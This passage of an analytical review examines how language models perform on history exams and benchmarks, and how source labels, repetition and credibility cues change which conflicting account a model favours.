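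The historians' standard alone is too low for a model that can search. A model that read the College's article carefully, checked that the author was a doctor and praised the references would behave much like most of the historians in the study, and it would be wrong. It should also be compared with fact-checkers on whether it looks for outside information about a source and whether it judges that information well. Fact-checkers save time by skipping most of the text, but speed matters less for a model, which can read a long page in seconds. It benefits from leaving the page because it can find information that the page's owner didn't supply.

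However, fact-checkers are not the better standard for every search. Fendt and colleagues describe lateral reading as relying mainly on the verdicts of third parties, which works only if someone has already looked into the source. An unpublished diary may never have been checked. Looking up Jeremy Lister would confirm that he was a British officer at Lexington but not settle who fired first. McGrew's *Internet or Archive?* compared fact-checkers, historians and students as they researched a contentious historical and political claim online, and found successful approaches among both the fact-checkers and the historians. A model that searches for answers to a historical question should therefore be compared with fact-checkers on how it finds out who is behind a page, and with historians on how it uses testimony once the source is identified.

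## History examinations and other tasks marked by human experts

Language models can take the same school examinations as people, and examiners can mark both with the same key. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tried this with the *matura*, the examination that Polish pupils take at the end of secondary school. They gave eight models the official history papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025.

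The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the newest were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Each paper had 36 to 39 questions. Every task except the final essay came with source material, such as a chronicle extract, a map, a photograph or a table. The models answered each question three times, in Polish and without worked examples. The marking followed the official guidelines, and an experienced *matura* examiner checked it.

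Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 96.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.2%. The pupils averaged 44.1%. Even the weakest model would have placed at or above the 94th percentile of pupils in every year. If anything, the rules favored the pupils, who could choose one of three essay topics while the models had to write on all three. But the pupils were school-leavers, so they are closer to the students in the Lexington study than to its historians.

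The pupils' hardest questions mostly combined a picture with a text, but the models were most reliable on those. The models' scores varied most on text-only questions, from 69.4% to 96.8%. Six of the eight models also scored noticeably lower on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 percentage points.

These results show how models perform against people on one exam paper, but not how the models earned their marks. A model could get a mark by comparing the sources, by remembering the events (or even the official answer, since the papers and keys are online), or by writing the kind of prose that examiners reward. The total score doesn't distinguish between these, though results on individual questions reveal a little more.

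### Dating events and dating documents

Models scored zero on 215 of 2,688 short answers. Trzoss and colleagues reviewed the questions involved and found two recurring errors. In one, which they call *source decontextualization*, a model reasons from what a source says without treating it as something a person wrote at a particular time. The students in the Lexington study read sources in much the same way.

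Trzoss and colleagues' main example is question 7 from the 2024 paper. Candidates had to say which of two fragments, A and B, described the later events, and justify their choice with information from both. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered correctly every time, but the other six models scored zero on all three attempts. According to Trzoss and colleagues, the six inferred the order by comparing the content of the fragments, when they should have considered the authorial context.

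The question as printed doesn't fit this explanation well, because it asks when the events happened, not when anyone wrote about them. Stiles and Lister, for example, wrote about Lexington years apart but described the same morning. In the Polish wording, both fragments also come from a single chronicle, so knowing the author would probably not have helped to tell them apart. A candidate had to recognize the events in each fragment, perhaps from the people or places in it, and put them in order. This required comparing the content of the fragments, as the six models did.

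The six models may have misdated the events. If they had guessed, they would have picked the right fragment about half the time, so either something in the text misled all six or the marker rejected their justifications. Neither explanation would show that the models had ignored who wrote the chronicle.

Question 11.2 from 2025 is better evidence because it asks when documents were made. Candidates had to say which of three quoted documents was the oldest, using the sources and their own knowledge. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 answered correctly every time, GPT-5.4 did so once in three attempts, and the other four models never did. The models that answered incorrectly recognized the documents but put them in the wrong order, so they either didn't know the dates or didn't use them.

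Question 24 from 2023 comes closest to sourcing as historians practice it. It asks whether two sources from communist Poland belonged to the same propaganda campaign, which depends on who made them and what they were for. The models averaged 46% on it. Trzoss and colleagues list it among the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, but they don't describe the wrong answers, so the reason for the low score is unclear.

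Trzoss and colleagues call the second recurring error *temporal disorientation*. One question asked whether a text described the fate of a military formation created by a treaty quoted in another source. Models named relevant people or ideas but put them in the wrong period or order. This closely resembles what may have gone wrong with the chronicle, so the two errors may overlap. The researchers don't report how many of the 215 zeros belong to each.

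Source decontextualization is therefore a useful name for a plausible weakness, but the published examples give little evidence that models have it. Also, none of the thirteen questions printed in the appendix requires deciding what to believe when two sources contradict each other.

### Essays on the wrong side

The essay was worth 15 of the 60 points. Seven of the eight models came close to full marks on it, and the eighth, GPT-4o, averaged 90.1%.

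Some topics offered a thesis that a good answer should oppose or accept only in part, such as the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 argued in favor of such theses in two-thirds of its essays. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 11% and opposed them outright in 78%. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for essays that took the right side.

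Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the essay rewards fluent writing more than historical thinking. An examiner could reply that a marking scheme should credit a well-argued case on either side, and that a historian could make a respectable case for the Turkish wars. In that case, a high mark doesn't show that the model reached a sound conclusion. The essay task also included no source material, so a quarter of the marks on each paper didn't depend on reading documents.

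### Harder questions written by historians

The same kinds of model did far worse on ProHist-Bench, a test about the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the test, for which six historians wrote questions and reference answers based on 125 works of history, official records and research papers. The test has 400 questions and 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. For most questions, the model must explain a term, give a short factual account or write a discussion. For 40 questions, it must write an essay as a candidate would have done at the time.

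Gao and colleagues tested eighteen models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the best score excluding the period essays, 28.14 out of 100. Half of the models scored below 15 or failed to produce a usable result. On the period essays, Qwen3-Max, another Alibaba model, scored 87.08, and most models met nearly all the criteria for classical style. These essays have strict formal rules, which models evidently follow well.

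The criteria most relevant to conflicting sources concern what Gao and colleagues call "viewpoint integration". The best model met about 23% of these criteria, and most models met between 2% and 12%. Gao and colleagues infer that models are poor at resolving conflicting historical records.

The test doesn't fully support this. In the standard version, the models received no documents, so they had to recall what different scholars had argued. A model that couldn't recall a view, or left it out of a short answer, would fail the criterion without having weighed one account against another. Only 97 of the 10,891 criteria are of this type. The historians also discarded questions so contested that they couldn't agree on stable criteria, and those might have been the best questions for studying how models handle disagreement.

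The results also look less bad when compared with those of human experts. About twenty history professors and doctoral students answered for comparison, some from memory and some with reference works. The best models were competitive with them on the discussion questions and the period essays. On terms and facts, the models fell far behind the historians who used reference works. So the clearest gap was in precise knowledge, though the paper's title and the low scores might suggest a failure of reasoning.

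Small changes in the prompt also affected scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 26.0 with what Gao and colleagues call "professional prompting" and 20.1 when told to reason step by step. With retrieved documents, it scored only 15.9. Gao and colleagues blame the low score on the search collections, which they say contain little good material on ancient China, and on passages that were often noisy or irrelevant. This suggests that bad passages can hurt a model's answers, but it doesn't show what the model would do with two good passages that disagree.

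Historians wrote the criteria, but a language model, DeepSeek-R1, marked the answers. In a trial on fifty answers, its marks correlated with historians' marks at 0.77, which is good but imperfect. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also among the models tested and came second with 26.87. The ranking is close, so a different marker would make it more convincing, though the result doesn't prove favoritism.

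Frog in Well's *Want to AI proof your degree?* (2026), a post on a blog about Chinese history, makes a more basic objection. It compares the questions to "an undergraduate exam written by a rather dull teacher" and argues that answering them is only a proxy for doing history. Historians look for sources that can answer their questions, and change the questions when the sources can't. The post wrongly treats the 125 works as material given to the models, when the historians used them to write the test. But its main objection is a good one, because a model could answer every question correctly without deciding what any source was useful for.

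### Why the scores disagree

Language models have scored 96.6% on one history test and 28% on another. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five tests of historical ability and found patterns that may help explain the gap. Models did much worse when the questions were unlikely to have been in their training data, when the subject was global instead of Western history, and when they had to write answers instead of choosing from a list. Hutchinson concludes that the models are good at recognizing patterns but can't yet reason historically.

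Five tests are too few to separate these influences cleanly, because tests differ in many other ways, such as difficulty. Hutchinson also submitted the paper in November 2025, before the newest models in the Polish study came out. The Polish study fits the conclusion poorly, because its best models scored over 96% even though many questions required written answers and about half concerned Poland.

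Obscure facts can evidently make multiple-choice tests hard for models, too. The test in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* draws on a databank about 600 historical societies, and models from 2024 scored between 33.6% and 46% on questions with four options.

An answer marked wrong may also be more defensible than the one in the marking key. One question in that test asks whether mutilation was associated with cults and rituals in Japan between 1568 and 1603. The correct answer is supposedly "present", because the Japanese built a mound from ears collected during their campaign against Korean and Chinese forces. Frog in a Well doubts that this shows mutilation was part of religious ritual. A model that rejected "present" for this reason would lose the mark, even though its reading of the evidence was more careful than that of the person who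 wrote the key.

### When one account is known to be false

The tests so far mostly cover history on which scholars can agree. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) chose events of which a government or political movement has promoted a false version. Their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, has 500 such events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each has a factual account and a revisionist one. For example, a waste tank exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals in 1957 and spread radiation over nearby villages, but Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

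Ortu and colleagues turned each event into eleven requests, such as a plain question, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. They sent these to five small or medium-sized models. Three other models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

With neutral requests, the share of non-factual answers ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. Few of these answers endorsed the revisionist account outright. More often they left out or softened the worst facts, or presented both versions as equally valid. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most non-factual answers, while fact checks and textbook passages produced some of the fewest.

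When the request explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the share rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. The models were willing to write propaganda on request, but this is weak evidence of which account they would have believed, since a historian could also write a convincing speech for a Soviet official while knowing that it was false.

Even the neutral results don't show how a model weighs sources, because the model received none. One model, asked to write a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, invented a dam failure that killed hundreds of people. This account is wrong, but it isn't the Soviet version either. The model may not have known about the Kyshtym disaster, or may not have realized that the request referred to it.

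The marking scheme also assumes that one account is right. That is reasonable for Kyshtym, where an answer that treated the official story as an equally good interpretation would deserve a low score. But a model that always chose the mainstream account could do well on HistoricalMisinfo and still handle Lexington badly, because the sources don't settle who fired first.

This study also had the least input from historians, despite its subject. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that no historians wrote the accounts or marked the answers. Five people did mark a sample of thirty answers, and the judging models agreed with the human majority on 86% of them.

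### Who a source is and why it matters

A test from journalism comes closer to the details that historians look for. Reporters often explain who their sources are and how those sources know what they know. In *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026) tested whether models could find this information. Trained students at Santa Clara University marked 645 statements from sources in 43 news stories. For each statement, they recorded the source's type, name and title. They also recorded the reporter's *source justification*, which is any text explaining why the source is in the story, such as what the person witnessed or how a new law affects them.

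Thirteen models then did the same job, with the same definitions as the students. The table gives the lowest and highest scores.

| What the model had to find | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The statement that came from a source | 61.8% | 83.7% |
| Type of source | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| Name of source | 79.9% | 89.8% |
| Title of source | 79.8% | 89.5% |
| Why the source was in the story | 27.9% | 56.2% |

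The models were good at finding names and titles but much worse at finding the reason for including a source. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest at finding the reason, and Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest. The same gap could matter when a model reads historical documents. A model might correctly report that Lister was a British officer without considering what he could have seen or why he would blame the militia.

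Some of the errors are debatable, though. One story about voting rights in Nebraska quoted a man named King on how it felt to be able to vote. The students chose a passage saying that he would first be able to vote in the 2024 presidential election season, unless a proposed law passed sooner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the description of King as a former felon who had regained his voting rights, and the benchmark counted this as wrong. Many readers would think this description better explains why the reporter quoted him. Two students who marked the same six stories agreed closely, but they had learned the same rules, so their agreement doesn't show that other answers were unreasonable.

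In another example, a story about OpenAI reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about a research paper. The reporter explained that this came from an email Altman had written to colleagues, which *The New York Times* had viewed. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 all left the justification blank. This error is harder to excuse than the previous one, because the source of the claim was in the text and the instructions had told the models to look for explanations like this.

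The models also tended to miss unnamed sources. Three of them overlooked a sentence beginning "Several of them said", which the students had marked as coming from an unnamed group. Historians need to notice such phrases, because a vague attribution often hides how few people made a claim.

Vincent and colleagues ran the models with reasoning turned off, and newer models may well do better. The models also only had to copy out a reporter's explanation, not assess it. A model that found the sentence about Altman's email might still give the claim no more weight than an anonymous rumor. A model that missed the sentence might have noticed it if a second story had denied that the email existed.

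## Experiments that change only the source label

An experiment with source labels can show whether a model used the source of a text, which an exam score can't show. Researchers give a model two texts that contradict each other, record its answer, and then repeat the test with the same texts credited to different sources. Models tend to favor a text because of where it appears in the input, so careful experiments present each pair in both orders.

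Early work on conflicting texts did not include source labels. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave five models one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, and counted how often the answer agreed with each. When they added an opening line to a paragraph saying that the text was about the question, answers agreed with that paragraph much more often. Adding scientific references made little difference or even reduced agreement. The models' answers seemed to depend much more on how well a paragraph matched the question than on its style or signs of credibility.

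Those models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, were never given a web address or a publication date. More recent models may also respond to signs of credibility, including misleading ones. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that invented statistics made a source seem more credible to all six models it tested.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of source labels alone. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings, events and other things, so no model could know the answer from training. They presented the facts in tables to remove differences in writing style. For example, two tables might give different nationalities for a fictional woman called Sarah Kim. They then credited the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals.

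Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, had to choose between the two answers, A and B. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to an answer, first without labels and then with them:

*Source preference = probability of A with labels − probability of A without labels*

The researchers first scaled the probabilities of A and B to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.44 and B 0.36 when the tables have no source labels, with the rest going to other words. After scaling, A has 0.44 ÷ 0.80, or 55%. If A rises to 70% when its table is labeled as coming from a government agency and the other as coming from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. With the tables in the opposite order, the same answer might rise from 45% to 57%, a preference of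 12 points. The average is 13.5 points. Subtracting the unlabeled probability removes any advantage the answer already had because of its table's contents or position.

All thirteen models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

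A consistent ranking can still have little influence on the answer. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, preferred government agencies to social media users by only 3.4 points.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without presenting any conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model said it preferred the same source that its behavior favored, but the stated preference was significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference was the opposite of the behavior. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B tended to choose facts credited to younger people but named older people as more credible. Asking a model how credible a source is therefore does not reliably predict how the model will use that source.

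A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence containing the correct answer, credited either to a reputable source or to something like an anonymous post. The models' stated confidence was higher with the reputable source, but their accuracy didn't always improve. This test isolates the effect of the source label less well than the one with tables, because a language model wrote the evidence and its wording could vary along with the source.

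The models in *Whose Facts Win?* rarely declined to choose between the tables. In one version of the experiment, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". When the tables had no source labels, nothing favored either one, so a careful reader should have picked this option every time. Only Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability above 50%. Adding labels made little difference for most models, and nine of the thirteen still gave the option less than 13%.

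### How repetition reversed the ranking

The preference for government agencies reversed when two less trusted sources gave the same information. Schuster and colleagues showed the models one table from a government agency and a conflicting table repeated by two social media users. All thirteen models favored the social media version, with an average shift of 34 points.

To check whether this shift was a reasonable response to a second witness, the researchers tried two variations, which showed that the models were responding mainly to seeing the text twice. When a single table carried both users' names, the number of sources was the same, but the average shift was only 6 points and the models still sided with the government. When both copies of the table came from the same user, there was no second witness, yet the shift was 30 points.

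Mulliken's deposition is one text with 34 names, like the single table with two names, so this result suggests that the extra signatures alone might not sway a model much. Two web pages reprinting Lister's narrative could sway it more, though copied reports on the web rarely match as closely as these tables do.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. They trained it on newspapers and individuals, tested it on government agencies and social media users, and added an instruction to consider credibility.

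When a government table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the shift caused by repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. The improvement carried over to types of source that the training hadn't included. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked in this simple setting. On the real web, duplicates are harder to identify, and a model shouldn't ignore a second account just because it agrees with the first.

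### A bad source with no competitor

Choosing the better of two sources is easier for models than rejecting a bad source when there is no competing one. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents in the style of sites ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. Each had a web address or other source label and appeared among irrelevant web pages in the input.

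The test has three tasks, and in each the model is told to ignore untrustworthy sources. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contains the answer to a question, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document give slightly different numbers, and the model should use the trustworthy one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from two documents and should leave out anything found only in the untrustworthy one.

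The table shows how often five models made an error when the untrustworthy document came from 4chan. For the second and third tasks, the other document came from *Britannica*.

| Model | Answering from 4chan alone | Choosing between the two | Summarizing the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
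| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose *Britannica* over 4chan, but it nearly always repeated 4chan's answer when it was given no other. The models repeated answers from fan fiction at least as often as answers from 4chan. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on this task, repeated the fan fiction answer 71.3% of the time.

Ahdritz and Kleiman argue that the models recognize differences in quality but have trouble not copying the text they are given. One of Gemini's summaries supports this. The plan for it described a fan-fiction page as creative writing that should be used only if another source backed it up. No other source did, but the finished summary still mentioned the "Climate Resilience Grant Program" from the story.

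The tasks also require different judgments. Choosing between two numbers only requires comparing their sources, while rejecting the only available number requires judging that its source isn't good enough. The summaries posed a similar challenge because each document contributed its own facts, and there was usually no alternative to the 4chan fact. This may be why o3 did so much worse on the summaries than on direct contradictions.

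Some errors look more like caution than gullibility. Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired real Reuters articles with real articles from unreliable sites and inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate was 24%, but it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, which would account for nearly all of its errors. In one case, it recognized that Reuters was more trustworthy but wouldn't say whether Colin Powell's shirt had been yellow or pink. This is scored as a failure to use available information about the sources. A historian would probably lean toward Reuters too, but might reasonably decline to state the color as fact.

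### What newer models do with a label

Much stronger models have since replaced those in the SMeL Test, but later experiments on related skills suggest that better general ability doesn't automatically bring better use of sources.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. They first asked a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. Then they told the model that a particular news site had given a number, usually a wrong one, and asked the question again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability, according to published ratings.

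When two sites made the same claim, the more reliable one changed the model's answer more only 51% to 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. The size of the change correlated at 0.03 with the site's reliability and at 0.07 with its popularity, so neither had much influence. Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. GPT-5 scored highest on the first skill and about average on the second.

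Part of the problem was that models misjudged how reliable the sites were. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ratings. The models also didn't fully use their own ratings, which correlated at 0.46 with how much they changed their answers. Asking models to rate a site before reconsidering their answers improved their use of sources, so a simple instruction may help.

These results are about conflict with the model's memory, so they are harder to compare with the reading of historical documents. A model that knows the right number should reject a wrong one, even from a reliable site. In nearly half of the trials, the models didn't change their answers, which left the source little chance to matter. Still, Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users, who generally agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source.

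In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. The professor's hints had the most influence, and the dog's had about as much as the friend's.

Guo and colleagues then stated how accurate the source of the hint was and compared two of the models with a probability calculation. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the answer it suggests by 3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*). A hint from a source that is right 70% of the time should multiply the odds by seven. A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its hint should not change the odds, and a hint from a source that is never right should rule the answer out.

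Both models moved toward the hinted answer even when its source was right only 25% of the time, or never. They moved away from an answer when the hint explicitly said it was wrong, but had more difficulty working out that a suggestion from a source that is always wrong counts against the answer. All three models in the study had only about two or three billion parameters, so a larger model might well do this correctly.

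Labels also affected models that ran their own searches. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied twelve such models choosing items in three domains. When an item from a favored site met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavored site, the models chose it about two-thirds of the time. They almost never chose the worse item when it came from the disfavored site. Hiding the source or filling in missing information about the items weakened the preference. This suggests that models sometimes use a site's reputation in place of details they don't have, as people do.

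### Political leanings and news outlets

Label experiments can separate the effect of a news outlet's political reputation from the effect of what an article says. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Twelve models had to pick one of three articles on each event, with the outlets' names shown, hidden or swapped between articles.

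Most of the models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets. Showing the outlets' names strengthened this tendency, and swapping the names changed which articles the models chose. An article with a right-leaning perspective did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favor any source hardly reduced the imbalance and sometimes increased it. Smaller models tended to have weaker preferences.

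The swaps show that the outlets' names mattered, but they can't show that the models preferred the outlets for their politics. A model might instead have learned that some outlets have a better reputation for accuracy. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equally good records for accuracy, and agree on who should judge those records.

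*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of news outlets with those from two rating organizations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Such comparisons depend on the raters' judgment. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which examined models' views of eight outlets, describes Media Bias/Fact Check as contested and focused on the English-speaking world. The paper therefore treats agreement with those ratings as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof that a model has judged an outlet correctly.

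### Comparisons with people

Turkish grammar can show whether people and models respond to a source's trustworthiness. A past-tense verb can end in *-DI*, which usually suggests that the speaker saw the event or is committed to the claim, or in *-mIş*, which suggests hearsay or inference. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences beginning, for example, "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water" or "According to the lady next door, the water". The information was secondhand in both cases, and only the source's trustworthiness differed.

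When people used one of the two endings, they chose *-DI* 68% of the time for trusted sources and 52% for less trusted ones, although no one had asked them to judge the source.

Ten language models were much less consistent. When they could fill the blank with any text, many didn't produce a usable ending. Gemma-3-27B shifted in the same direction as people, from 98.5% *-DI* for trusted sources to 88.9% for the others, but Orbita shifted 14 percentage points in the opposite direction. When the models had to choose between two completed verbs, most shifted slightly in the right direction, but none of the shifts remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

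Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models. The free completions support this better than the forced choices do. In the forced choices, most models matched the expected ending 50% to 58% of the time, which they call close to chance. But native speakers would have scored only about 58% by the same measure, because both endings are often acceptable. The best model's 16-point shift was also about as large as the native speakers' shift. Most of the ten models were small and built or adapted for Turkish, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest models available now.

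*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) found that language models can match sources to subjects more strictly than people do. Guan gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, obscure New Age statements credited to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People had rated the same statements in an earlier international study, and the people in Guan's sample gave the scientist 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models usually preferred the spiritual leader, but they usually preferred the scientist when Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics.

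The models seem to have matched each speaker to the kind of language they associated with that speaker. It is hard to call either the people or the models wrong, because the statements were meaningless by design. The experiment also used only two statements of each kind.

Another of Guan's comparisons suggests that models may exaggerate such differences when they imitate people. When people imagined a trusted expert saying that the mechanism behind one of their beliefs was a mystery, their confidence fell by an average of 1.13 points for scientific beliefs and 0.61 for religious ones. When models answered as those same people, confidence fell by a similar amount for scientific beliefs but hardly at all for religious ones.

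Guan's third experiment, which had no human participants, comes closer to a historian's question about what a source could know. Two people in a fictional village forecast a river's level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Each then explained events with hidden causes, such as a recurring fever that might come from conditions in the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground.

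Five of the six models gave the better forecaster's natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence, out of 100, than the other forecaster's. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the better forecaster hardly any extra credence for either kind. That could be the more careful answer, since predicting a river well doesn't make someone an expert on fevers. But the forecaster's record also didn't affect Llama's credence in other claims about the river, where it should probably have counted for something.

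The models' answers also depended on how the forecaster claimed to know. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, the advantage on natural explanations fell by 5 to 18 points in every model, even though the record of correct forecasts was the same. A historian might make a similar adjustment on learning that a witness had relied on a dream.

### From types of source to particular authors

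The type of source behind a claim is a useful start for sourcing, because it can indicate what the author was able to know. *Whose Facts Win?* matched its invented government agencies to the subject, such as a civil registry for facts about a person. A historian would also trust a registry over an unknown social media user on a date of birth, because registries record births. The experiment can't show whether models preferred the registry for this reason or simply because it was official. A conflict between a social media user and an agency with no reason to hold the record, such as a fisheries department, would help distinguish the two.

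Other results suggest that models don't apply one fixed ranking to every subject. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name was on health research, but only 19% when it was on computer vision research. Schuster and colleagues found a slight preference for newspapers from the same place as the person or thing in question. Together with Guan's result on river forecasters, these findings are reasonable evidence that models can consider what a source is likely to know.

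There is less evidence that language models consider a source's motives. Guo and colleagues came closest to testing this when they attributed hints to a malicious actor, and the small models still moved slightly toward the suggested answer. The sources in *Whose Facts Win?* had nothing to gain from their claims, so the experiment couldn't test whether the models would notice a motive.

The Lexington documents show why motive matters. A model that followed the ranking of source types would put Joseph Warren's official letter and the *London Gazette*, the British government's newspaper, above John Barker's private diary. Wineburg's historians ranked the diary near the top. A model reading the real documents might agree with them, because Barker's admission about his own men would give it a reason to depart from the usual ranking.

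Some developers may prefer to build a ranking into the search itself. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its source type:

*Score = similarity to the question × weight for the source type*

The researchers set the weight for each type of source by hand. Peer-reviewed research got 0.95, government 0.90, established news 0.75, user-generated content 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The software then chose the five documents with the highest scores.

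The researchers tested this on ten health questions and a collection of 120 documents, ten of which were deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. This is surprising because they defined relevance by topic, not by source. Perhaps the trusted types of source in this small collection happened to contain more of the relevant documents.

The method was much less successful at keeping out misleading documents. Across the ten questions, these documents filled 16 of the 50 places before the change and 14 after it, and results got worse on two questions. The researchers ran no significance test and call the findings exploratory. They also note that anyone could get around the weights by giving a misleading document a false but respectable label.

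Accurate labels could also cause trouble for a historian. Suppose Barker's diary has a similarity of 0.80 to a question about Lexington and is labeled an unknown source, while the *Gazette* report has a similarity of 0.50 and is labeled government. The diary would score 0.28 and the report 0.45. In a large collection, the diary might not rank in the top five, in which case the model would never receive Barker's admission.

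## Experiments on copied and independent reports

A second document corroborates the first only if it could have disagreed, so a reprint adds no corroboration, however many newspapers carry it. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could reverse a model's preference between two conflicting sources. More recent experiments use a simpler case, in which every report agrees, and test whether a model detects how many independent sources there are.

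### Why corroboration depends on independence

Suppose a reader puts the odds that a claim is true at 1 to 4, or 20%, and each report of it is three times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If three reports are independent, the reader multiplies by three each time:

*Odds = 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4*

If the three reports are independent, the odds are 27 to 4, a probability of 87%. But if the second and third copy the first, they would say the same thing whether the claim was true or false, so each multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them at 3 to 4. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will think the claim is 87% likely when the evidence supports only 43%.

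Many real cases fall between these extremes. Lister's account of Lexington, for example, adds something to Pitcairn's, though less than an account from a witness who couldn't have heard Pitcairn's version would. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula for such partial dependence. In its model, several reports draw on one source, which may be wrong, and each report may add its own error. The table applies the formula to the example above, with each report right 75% of the time.

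| Correlation between the reports' errors | Odds after three agreeing reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 6.1 to 4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| 1 (copies) | 3 to 4 | 43% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the shared source is right 86% of the time and each report misstates it 16% of the time. Even this dependence removes more than half of what the second and third reports would add if they were independent.

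### How often newspapers copy each other

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in a random sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. Its software compared runs of five words near the start of each article and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the software couldn't detect reworded copies and the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so many matching articles were missing.

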